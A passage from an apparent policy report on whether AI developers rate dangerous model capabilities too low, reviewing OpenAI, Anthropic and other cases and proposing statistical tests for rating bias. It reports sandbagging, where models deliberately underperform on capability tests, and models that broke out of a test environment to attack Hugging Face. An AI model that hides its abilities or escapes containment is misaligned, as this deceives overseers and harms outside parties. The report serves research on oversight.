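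Google DeepMind (2025) described its risk assessments more fully in September 2025, including explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. It added a new set of capability levels in April 2026. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 answers much of the criticism about biology by giving benchmarks, computing budgets and reasons for the verdict.

Anthropic's assessment of automated AI research is harder for outsiders to check. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of its task-based tests, so the company did not run them for Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of research speed, many of which it removed from the public version of its risk report.

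### When the model itself underperforms

A test result can also be too low because the model performs below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that recognises a test for a dangerous ability such as hacking and deliberately does badly. Its developer might then install safeguards that are too weak. Testers can easily find and correct for an open refusal, but a deliberate wrong answer can look like a genuine mistake.

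There is evidence that current models can deliberately underperform when asked. OpenAI instructed Astra to give worse answers than it could and to hide this, and the company's monitoring seldom caught it. This does not show that Astra would underperform without being told to.

Anthropic looked for unprompted sandbagging in 800 randomly chosen records of dangerous-capability tests by having another AI model rate each one. The check found none that would have affected the results. This is mildly reassuring, but the check could miss a model that hides its intentions well. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

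Unlike developer bias, sandbagging could mislead even a developer that wants an accurate result, and it could mislead an independent assessor just as easily. Independent testing would reduce the effect of developer bias, but the assessor would still need technical methods for detecting when a model is holding back.

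## Have AI developers rated their models too low?

The public record to December 2026 contains little more than a dozen cases that bear on how often developers have rated a dangerous model below a threshold it had crossed. Most of them are at OpenAI. The most serious dispute about a rating concerns the models that attacked Hugging Face. In most of the other disputes, critics accepted the company's rating and argued about what it obliged the company to do or publish.

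### A High rating with a condition attached

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first new model it treated as High in cyberattack capability. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, explains how the company reached this rating. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tested these skills with professional-level hacking puzzles, 15 simulated networks and a set of real flaws in web applications. OpenAI thought that even a model that passed all three tests might not be High, because the tests were easier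 than real attacks. Earlier models had failed at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI treated it as High because it could no longer rule that level out.

The new model was clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the simulated networks, succeeding in 12 of the 15 compared with 8. The two scored the same on the puzzles and nearly the same on the web applications, at 90% and 87%. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the High level because it was not consistent enough, and the web test is the one that measures consistency. That test has 34 web applications with three attempts at each, so the gap between the models is about three attempts out of 102. If the web test decided the rating, GPT-5.2-Codex may have stayed below the threshold by chance.

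Nobody publicly objected that GPT-5.3-Codex's High cyber rating was too low. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against *misalignment* that its framework calls for at that rating (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group said that releasing the model without them broke SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

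OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified it in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have settled the wording before the release. It also doubted that the company could prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model already led international rankings for completing tasks on its own.

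OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. It assumed that the model lacked this autonomy, even though it had chosen to assume High cyber ability when it could not show that the model had it. The substitute tests may have been clear enough to justify the different treatment. But if OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cyber ability, it would have had to add the safeguards.

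The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the breach of SB 53 remains an allegation. Even if the allegation is correct, it would mainly show that OpenAI interpreted a duty narrowly, since the company had already accepted the rating that would trigger that duty.

### Did the models behind the Hugging Face attack reach Critical?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts argued the attack met OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards.

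OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rates Sol High for cyberattacks, below Critical. To rule out Critical, OpenAI gave Sol a large computing budget and had it spend days looking for unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Sol found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that the model searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work.

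Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can either exploit unknown flaws or carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. The only test that the system card lists under the Critical threshold is OpenAI's search for flaws, which measures the first ability. In February OpenAI had also tested whole attacks on simulated networks, but those simulations do not appear among its own cyber tests for Sol. OpenAI therefore had less evidence about the second ability, which the attack on Hugging Face more closely resembles.

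Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the definition, because they had worked independently over a weekend. But he also thought this was open to argument, because the first part of the definition requires flaws "of all severity levels" and the models may not have used the most severe kind. The second part was also debatable, because Hugging Face may not have been a well-defended target and the attack may not have been new in kind. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if such an attack was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

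OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models had met the definition. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", as High, not Critical. It did not mention a rating for the unreleased model, saying only that Astra had not taken part in the attack.

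The unreleased model's rating matters more than Sol's because the unreleased model carried out most of the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Critics could compare the attack with Sol's published rating, but the more capable model had no published rating. OpenAI's framework also applies to models under development, so the company should have had its own assessment of this model.

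The technical report appeared on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The Next Web reports that an internal team saw models reach the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Several weeks before it published Sol's rating, OpenAI therefore had evidence of what its models could do outside the planned tests. A company rating a model's cyber ability should want to know that the model reached the internet from a faulty test environment, even though this does not make the model Critical.

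The attack also depended on what the models were inclined to do. OpenAI later gave Sol some of the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity evaluation, in a simulated environment and without the safeguards it applies to released models. OpenAI reported on 1 September that in 56% of these tests, Sol tried to compromise the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Astra, which is better at cyberattacks, never did. A test of whether a model can break into a particular program would not detect this inclination, even if it measured the model's skill perfectly.

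Astra's rating helps show where OpenAI sets the threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra built complete attacks on a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system, which Sol had not managed. OpenAI seems to have applied the first part of its definition consistently to both models.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security professionals that refuses fewer of their requests, too low. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find two previously unknown flaws in the Chrome browser that an attacker could combine to get past the browser's protections. The Next Web reports that OpenAI rated the model High, below Critical, with a system card to follow. Human guidance may explain the difference from Astra, because the first part of the definition covers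 only what a model can do without such guidance, but readers cannot check this from the rating alone.

OpenAI's tests reasonably support Sol's High rating for finding and exploiting flaws. It is still unclear whether the rating is right for whole attacks, and even less clear for the unreleased model.

### What outsiders found when they tested the same models

Outside assessors also tested Sol before its release. AISI and Irregular, a security company, compared it with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and OpenAI published their results in the system card:

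| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: expert hacking puzzles | 85% | 95% |
| AISI: complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 2 of 10 attempts | 7 of 10 attempts |
| AISI: reach step 21 of 23 on a network with more defences | 1 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Irregular: find and exploit unknown flaws in current products | 11 of 205 challenges | 19 of 197 challenges |
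| Irregular: long attack scenarios, average success | About 25% | 28% |

AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone had given it access and told it to attack. Irregular found that Sol discovered serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but had trouble with well-defended targets and with organising an attack. These findings fit a High rating better than a Critical one.

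These results leave a lot of uncertainty, however. Sol solved none of Irregular's nine hardest challenges, but a model with a 10% chance of solving each one would fail all nine about 39% of the time. AISI also warned that its simulated networks were much smaller and simpler than real ones. Sol never completed the network with more defences, but on three attempts it came within two steps of the end.

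If Sol's rating was too low, the outside tests did not reveal the error. AISI had no stake in Sol's release, so this is evidence that OpenAI's self-interest does not entirely explain the rating. A general weakness of capability tests would be a better explanation. But the outside testers tested Sol, not the unreleased model, and the public knows their findings on Sol mainly through OpenAI's summary.

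The outside test results for GPT-5.3-Codex were less alarming than OpenAI's rating of the model. Irregular let the model take up to 1,000 steps on each challenge and made it continue when it gave up or asked for a hint. It did much better than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had rated below High, at attacking simulated networks (86% against 68%). It was about the same at avoiding detection (53% against 52%) and slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%). It also failed all of Irregular's long attack scenarios. Someone who saw only these results might well have rated the model below High.

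OpenAI was already treating Sol as High in biology, and an outside assessment also agrees with that rating. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Sol and a less restricted variant with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. The two models achieved the highest scores so far on several of SecureBio's expert-level tests. On one, Sol scored about nine percentage points higher than GPT-5.5. SecureBio concluded that Sol could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, though it had important weaknesses in judgement.

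The clearest disagreement in the other direction is an older one. METR's score for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.6 on AI research tasks was more than twice Anthropic's own. The gap is not known to have changed the model's rating.

In tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, Apollo Research found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions in fields such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain this. In some cases its written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Such underperformance could lower a model's scores on tests run by either the developer or outsiders. It did not lead OpenAI to give GPT-5.3-Codex a low rating in biology, because the company was treating the model as High regardless.

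### Risk tiers that OpenAI did not publish

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Under it, the company assesses each new model for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It assigns the model a tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier has its own safeguards.

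In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by not publishing these tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint covers the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, its full release in July and Astra in September. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements.

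This reply does not explain why the tiers were missing. The omission may matter little for cyberattacks and biological weapons, since OpenAI had published ratings for both under the older framework. Readers already knew that the company considered Astra Critical for cyberattacks, and they would have learned little more from a tier number.

Loss of control is different because the Preparedness Framework has no rating for it, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about 50 pages to whether the model respects restrictions, deceives users or can evade monitoring, including tests by AISI and Apollo. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally based on this work, but it did not publish one, so outsiders could not tell which of the promised safeguards should apply.

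The possible penalty depends on how the state counts violations. At up to $1 million per violation, the three releases could bring a fine of up to $3 million, or $12 million if each of the four missing tiers counts separately for each release. This allegation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can look for a tier in a published document, but it does not show that OpenAI underestimated any of the models.

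### What California alleges

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The suit mainly concerns what the company said and did about safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

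In the complaint, the attorney general accuses OpenAI of testing models "it knew to be dangerous" in an environment they could break out of. If this is right, OpenAI had a realistic view of the danger but did too little about it, and a more accurate rating might have changed nothing.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also says the company has obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The court has not yet decided whether these allegations are true.

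The suit could still force OpenAI to hand over internal documents, which may show how staff rated the unreleased model before the attack and whether anyone had argued for a Critical rating. Such documents could help distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate underrating, which the published reports cannot do.

### High ratings as a precaution, and what they cost

Developers have also applied stricter safeguards without being sure that a model needed them. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in July 2025 for a similar reason, and has since done the same with the GPT-5 models.

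The evidence on biology was mixed enough that OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating. GPT-5.3-Codex and the earlier models that OpenAI compared it with beat the typical expert's 22% on virology questions with images. But they all scored below the median expert's 42% on questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures.

A high rating is stronger evidence of honesty if it costs the developer something. The table shows four occasions when a developer first applied a stricter level because it could not rule out the danger:

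| Model | Danger | Main visible costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons | Filters on a narrow range of topics, tighter security |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons | Filters and monitoring |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cyberattacks | Monitoring, identity checks for some users |
| Astra, August 2026 | Cyberattacks (Critical) | Paused work, monitoring of all use with tools, narrower access |

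The ratings in biology probably cost Anthropic and OpenAI little. Both companies had the safeguards ready and announced the ratings on the day they released the models, and few customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Once a company has built such safeguards, it can apply them to the next model at little extra cost.

Safeguards against cyberattacks affect more customers, because the same request can come from an attacker or from someone testing their own company's defences. OpenAI says that Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and that this could inconvenience legitimate users. It let them retry blocked requests with a less capable model. The company also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip to search automatically for ways around the safeguards. At an assumed $1.50 an hour,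 this would cost about $1 million, a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size.

In February, OpenAI accepted the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex but not the misalignment safeguards, some of which would have affected its own heavy use of the model for research. The extra monitoring that OpenAI introduced later in the year added about 20% overhead, which suggests why such safeguards could be burdensome. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI made this monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The February rating is therefore weaker evidence of caution than it first appears, because OpenAI read the framework in a way that removed what may have been one of the rating's more burdensome consequences.

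Astra is the best evidence that a developer will accept a rating that slows its own work. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra, did not restart its largest training run until 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September. But it released Astra only four weeks after its first finding, so the product was delayed only modestly.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. This fits its framework's rule on halting development if those controls count as the required specification of safeguards, but a stricter reading might require all development to stop first.

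The timing also makes Astra's rating harder to interpret. OpenAI reached its first finding about two weeks after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, when experts were publicly asking why its earlier models were not rated Critical. A low rating for a still more capable model would have invited close scrutiny. In the shading model, this means the expected penalty for understating the danger was unusually high, so even a developer inclined to shade its ratings might have rated Astra honestly. We don't know whether OpenAI would have given Astra the same rating under less scrutiny.

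On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI considers it unsuited to its current systems. Whether the new version is stricter or looser, the next Critical rating may have different consequences from Astra's.

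### Other developers

Most of these disputes concern OpenAI, but that does not show its ratings are worse than other companies'. OpenAI publishes detailed system cards that critics can compare with its promises, and the attack on Hugging Face drew attention to them.

Google DeepMind and xAI have faced criticism mainly for publishing late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model some weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a public commitment on safety reporting, while Google said it was honouring its commitments. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month. Early users therefore had no rating to examine, but we cannot infer from the delays whether the eventual ratings were too low.

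Google DeepMind has also been cautious at times. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for chemical and biological weapons, which the company sets below the actual threshold. The company also corrected its first published score on AI research itself when that score proved far too low.

Meta's best-known low measurement was of an OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 5% on exploiting software flaws. Meta was therefore not trying to keep its own product below a threshold, and the result shows that a very low score can come from poor elicitation alone.

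Chinese developers offer fewer ratings to compare with outside tests. The American testing centre CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found that they trailed leading American models on cyber tasks. But DeepSeek had not published a rating against a capability threshold of its own, so there was nothing to compare with CAISI's results.

### Which kind of case is most common?

The table groups the cases by what the developer did or allegedly did. GPT-5.3-Codex appears twice because OpenAI rated it cautiously and then interpreted the resulting obligation narrowly.

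| Kind of case | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low measurement | Sonnet 3.6 and Google DeepMind's model on AI research; GPT-5.6 Sol, if the critics are right |
| Narrow reading of a duty | GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the Midas Project |
| Missing or late report | Three OpenAI releases without risk tiers; Gemini 2.5 Pro; Grok 4 |
| High rating as a precaution | Claude Opus 4, Claude Mythos 5.1, ChatGPT Agent and the later GPT-5 models in biology; GPT-5.3-Codex in cyberattacks |

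California's suit fits none of these groups, because it concerns safeguards and what OpenAI said about them. Astra began as a precautionary case in August, but by September OpenAI had concluded that the model was Critical.

The most common ratings are high ones given as a precaution, especially if each later GPT-5 model counts separately. The most common complaints are about missing and late reports. The record contains no confirmed case of a developer rating a model below a threshold that later evidence proved it had already exceeded. Sol and the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack come closest.

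These counts are far too small for statistical analysis, and they depend on what outsiders can see. The Midas Project could find the missing tiers by reading three documents, but finding a low measurement requires access to the model, skilled testers and time. Developers also have good reason to announce that they have been cautious. Even if low measurements were common, we should therefore expect the public record to contain few of them and many precautionary ratings and missing reports.

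## How could a bias be told apart from honest error?

If OpenAI's critics are right, GPT-5.6 Sol was more dangerous than its High rating implied. OpenAI may have underrated it because it wanted a lower rating, because its tests were poor, or because it made a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong. A single case can't show which, but a large enough set of ratings might, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors.

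### Honest reasons for a low rating

Immature tests are the simplest explanation for underestimates. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the science of evaluating capabilities "nascent" and says that unexpected abilities are often found only after deployment.

Sometimes the evidence supports more than one verdict, as when experts disagree about how much a model helped them. In such cases, developers who are uncertain but unbiased should overestimate a model's capabilities about as often as they underestimate them.

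A model can also become more capable after its release, as users build better tools for it, so a rating that was accurate at release can be wrong a year later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the performance of AI systems in general was doubling every eight months in some areas, though a single model presumably gains less.

Incentives are the remaining explanation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to present their systems favourably and disclose selectively. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) blames the blind spots of self-evaluation on commercial incentives, but also on evaluator bias and one-off testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a more useful distinction between developers' limited understanding of risk and their misaligned incentives.

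| Explanation | Would a good outside team have found more at the time? | Is the error larger near the threshold? | Does it grow when crossing costs more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature tests | No | Possibly | No |
| Uncertainty | Sometimes more, sometimes less | No | No |
| Improvement after release | No | No | No |
| Incentives | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How missing tests delay the alarm

Errors from immature tests are easy to mistake for bias caused by incentives, because both can be larger near a threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how immature tests can produce this pattern. The model places danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and estimates a system's danger as the highest level that any test has detected.

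The accuracy of that estimate depends on the detection rate, *k*, which measures how thoroughly the tests cover each part of the scale. If *k* is constant and a system is *d* points over the threshold, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is *e*<sup>−*kd*</sup>. For a system two points over, this is 37% when *k* is 0.5 and 2% when *k* is 2. On average, the estimate is too low by about 1/*k*, which is 2 points when *k* is 0.5 and half a point when *k* is 2.

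Bova and colleagues then let danger rise by one point per step of AI progress and calculated how late the tests would notice:

| Coverage by tests | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | Average delay if noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Good throughout | Close to zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weak throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Good up to level 6, very thin above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
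| Weak up to level 6, very thin above | 40% | 1.27 steps |
| Threshold moved to where tests are very thin | Over 80% | About 1 step |

The delays in the last two rows look short only because they leave out the many crossings that the tests never notice.

The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues could not yet estimate detection rates from real evaluations. Their model also excludes false alarms, so every error in it is an underestimate, even if the developer is honest. Errors that grow around the threshold would not show that incentives are to blame, because errors also grow there if nobody has built tests for the next level of danger.

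Incentives may explain why nobody has built those tests. Bova and colleagues expect competition to reduce spending on new tests, so that estimates are accurate at first and then suddenly fall behind. They also describe "motivated reasoning", in which staff dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then put their remaining effort into justifying that decision, often under deadline pressure.

### The case that developers exaggerate danger

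Many critics think developers have an incentive to overstate dangerous capabilities, not underestimate them. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can be both sincere and good advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic are considering stock market listings, and investors will pay more for a technology that seems immensely powerful. The linguist Emily Bender similarly complained to the BBC about a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

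Warnings may also influence regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). On this view, Anthropic wants rules that it can afford and start-ups cannot. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that while cigarette makers in the 1950s cast doubt on the evidence of harm, AI companies talk about so many possible future risks that regulators neglect the present ones. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar point in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), citing military uses of AI as one neglected risk.

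The threat of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to rate a model's danger as high. A developer that overrates the danger loses some sales, while one that misses a danger may face a case like California's against OpenAI.

The companies reject the charge of fear-mongering. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks with a long statement about "inaccurate claims", according to Fortune (2025). Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Amodei was already discussing the risk of extinction in 2013, before either company existed. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe at 10% or more. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it does not show that the ratings are accurate, because people who sincerely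 fear AI might rate a model too high.

A developer can exaggerate the dangers of AI in general and still rate its own model too low at the threshold that would cost it money. A Critical rating can stop a training run, whereas a speech about extinction triggers no obligations.

Suppose investors are more impressed by each extra point of reported ability, but a score of 70 or more brings months of delay. A developer would then like to report 69, whether its model's true score is 60 or 72. Only a developer that values the publicity more than avoiding the delay would prefer to report 70 or more. Developers are most likely to prefer this where the safeguards are already in place and add little burden, as they did for most of the precautionary ratings in biology. Developers may therefore overstate capabilities at thresholds with light obligations and understate them at thresholds with heavy ones,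 so the average bias across both could be close to zero.

### Scores bunched under a threshold

If developers lower scores that come out slightly above a threshold, published scores should cluster just below the thresholds, as pollution readings did in Gujarat. Researchers can check this only if developers report numerical scores and publish their thresholds before testing.

If developers did not shade scores downward, roughly half of the scores within five points of a threshold should fall on each side. In a sample of 30 such scores, there would be only a 2% chance of finding 21 or more below the threshold. If shading put three quarters of such scores below it, a sample of 30 would reveal the shading, by having at least 21 below, about four times in five.

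However, few capability thresholds are numerical, and a developer can publish an honest score but interpret it in its own favor. Scores can also bunch just below a threshold because developers stopped training before reaching it, which complies with the rule. Their scores would look the same as those of developers that cheated.

### The developer's score against an outsider's

Comparing a developer's score with an outside assessor's score for the same model can separate genuine compliance from shading. If the developer reports 62 and the outsider reports 70, the difference is −8. A negative average over many models might only mean that outsiders are better at elicitation. But if the average is −6 for models near a threshold and −1 for the rest, the extra 5 points need another explanation. Missing tests would not explain them if both teams used the same tests, because the errors would cancel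 out. This method follows the budget studies, which compared governments over and under the 3% limit.

Developers' claims to customers offer a further check. Developers want high scores on the programming tests they advertise and, near a threshold, low scores on tests of cyberattacks. Suppose a company's own scores are 3 points above the outsider's in programming and 6 points below in cyberattacks. Its staff evidently know how to get good work out of the model, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the low cyberattack score. Researchers could also compare a safety rating with the abilities the company describes to buyers, much as the interest rates German banks charged cast doubt on their risk estimates. A prospectus for investors would be better evidence than advertisements, which exaggerate, because a company can be penalised for misleading investors.

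Few models have scores from both the developer and an outsider, even on ordinary benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 49,865 model-benchmark combinations and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of them. Only 180 combinations had results from both the developer and an outsider, and for those the developers had recorded none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download, included any outside evaluation.

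Organisations that test the same model often report different scores, even when no threshold gives them a reason to. Reuel and colleagues could compare organisations' scores in 181 cases, and the gap exceeded their 5% cut-off in 94 of them. Reported scores for GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

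Developers sometimes use their own AI model to grade answers. This seems to do little to favour that model, at least in cybersecurity. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a rival company's model regraded stored answers from nine models on 22 cybersecurity tasks. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 percentage points, which is how much GPT-5.4 lost when it no longer graded its own answers.

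### Ratings before and after a law

Researchers can estimate the effect of incentives when a new law makes crossing a threshold more burdensome for only some developers or dangers. Suppose that after the law takes effect, covered developers' scores go from 3 points below the outsiders' to 7 below, while other developers' scores go from 3 below to 4 below. The law's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −3 points.

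The data would have to include scores from both periods and both groups, which the current laws make difficult. New York's and Illinois's laws start on the same day, and like California's they cover nearly all the developers that matter. Uncovered developers are smaller, and their models are mostly further from any threshold. The laws also both add duties and penalise misleading statements. In the shading model, this raises both *C* and *k*, so a finding of no change could mean that two opposing effects cancelled out.

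Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 might be more informative. The company dropped its implied commitment to pause, which made a high rating less burdensome. If that burden had been lowering its ratings, they should have risen since then relative to outsiders' findings, while other companies' ratings should not have. But the evidence would be limited, because it comes from one company with a few models a year, and Anthropic changed its thresholds at the same time.

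### Ratings that later rise

Researchers could also retest old models to see which ratings were too low. They would need access to the original model, a dated record of the rating, and the threshold that applied at the time.

Upward revisions to capability ratings would be weak evidence of bias on their own. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI systems that may hide their abilities, notes that a system can pretend to be weaker than it is but not stronger. Test results can therefore establish a minimum for its ability but not a maximum. The same is true when weak elicitation hides an ability, so even honest ratings will tend to rise when developers reassess a model. Bias would show up as larger upward revisions for models the developer had rated just below a threshold than for other models.

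Researchers can separate a developer's error from later progress by retesting a model twice, once with the tools available at its release and once with today's. If the model first scored 42, then 52 with the older tools and 68 with today's, the developer missed 10 points and later tools added 16. The retested models should be chosen at random, because choosing the most suspicious ratings would make errors look more common than they are.

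### How many models it would take

The required sample depends on the size of the bias and on how much the differences between developers' and outsiders' scores vary. Assume that these differences have a standard deviation of 8 points, so that about two thirds of them lie within 8 points of the average. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real bias (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of models is then:

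*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (8 ÷ bias)²

| Comparison | To detect 4 points | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between developer and outsider | 32 models | 126 models |
| Models near a threshold against other models | 63 in each group | About 250 in each group |
| Covered and uncovered developers, before and after a law | 126 in each of four groups | About 500 in each of four groups |

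According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute evaluated over 30 models in its first two years, or roughly 15 a year. At that pace, it would need about two years to detect an average bias of 4 points. Comparing models near a threshold with others would take more than eight years, even if half of the models were near one. NIST, the American standards agency, says its testing centre CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but some may be of the same models.

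Epoch AI, a research group, counted 33 publicly disclosed models above the EU's computing threshold, and the median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 by the end of 2028. Many of these models will be far from any capability threshold or will never get a thorough outside test.

The calculation also understates the number of models needed, because it treats each one as independent evidence. If the same team at OpenAI tests five models with the same tools, it will probably repeat its mistakes, so those five results provide less evidence than results for five models from different companies. On the other hand, if developers and outside testers agreed on tools and computing budgets, their scores would vary less for reasons other than bias. Halving the standard deviation would cut the required number of models to about a quarter.

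The British institute says it has so far shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies, so it is better placed than academics to start. With 15 models near a threshold and 15 others, it could reliably detect an extra bias of about 8 points near thresholds. That would expose errors like the one in Anthropic's early tests of AI research ability, where METR's score was 30 points higher, if such errors were common near thresholds and rare elsewhere. Detecting a bias of 3 points, which would turn a 72 into a 69, would take about 112 models in each group, or about 15 years of testing at the institute's pace.

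## How should an independent assessor of AI capabilities be designed?

Researchers would need years of test results to detect a small bias in developers' ratings, but legislators are already drafting rules on outside assessment, so they will have to choose a design without knowing how large the bias is. The safest choice is a public body that tests models itself before it reads the developer's results, because this design would help whether low ratings come from self-interest or from weak elicitation. The rule that sets the threshold matters too, because it determines how much a developer gains by hiding a capability.

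### What legislators and researchers have proposed

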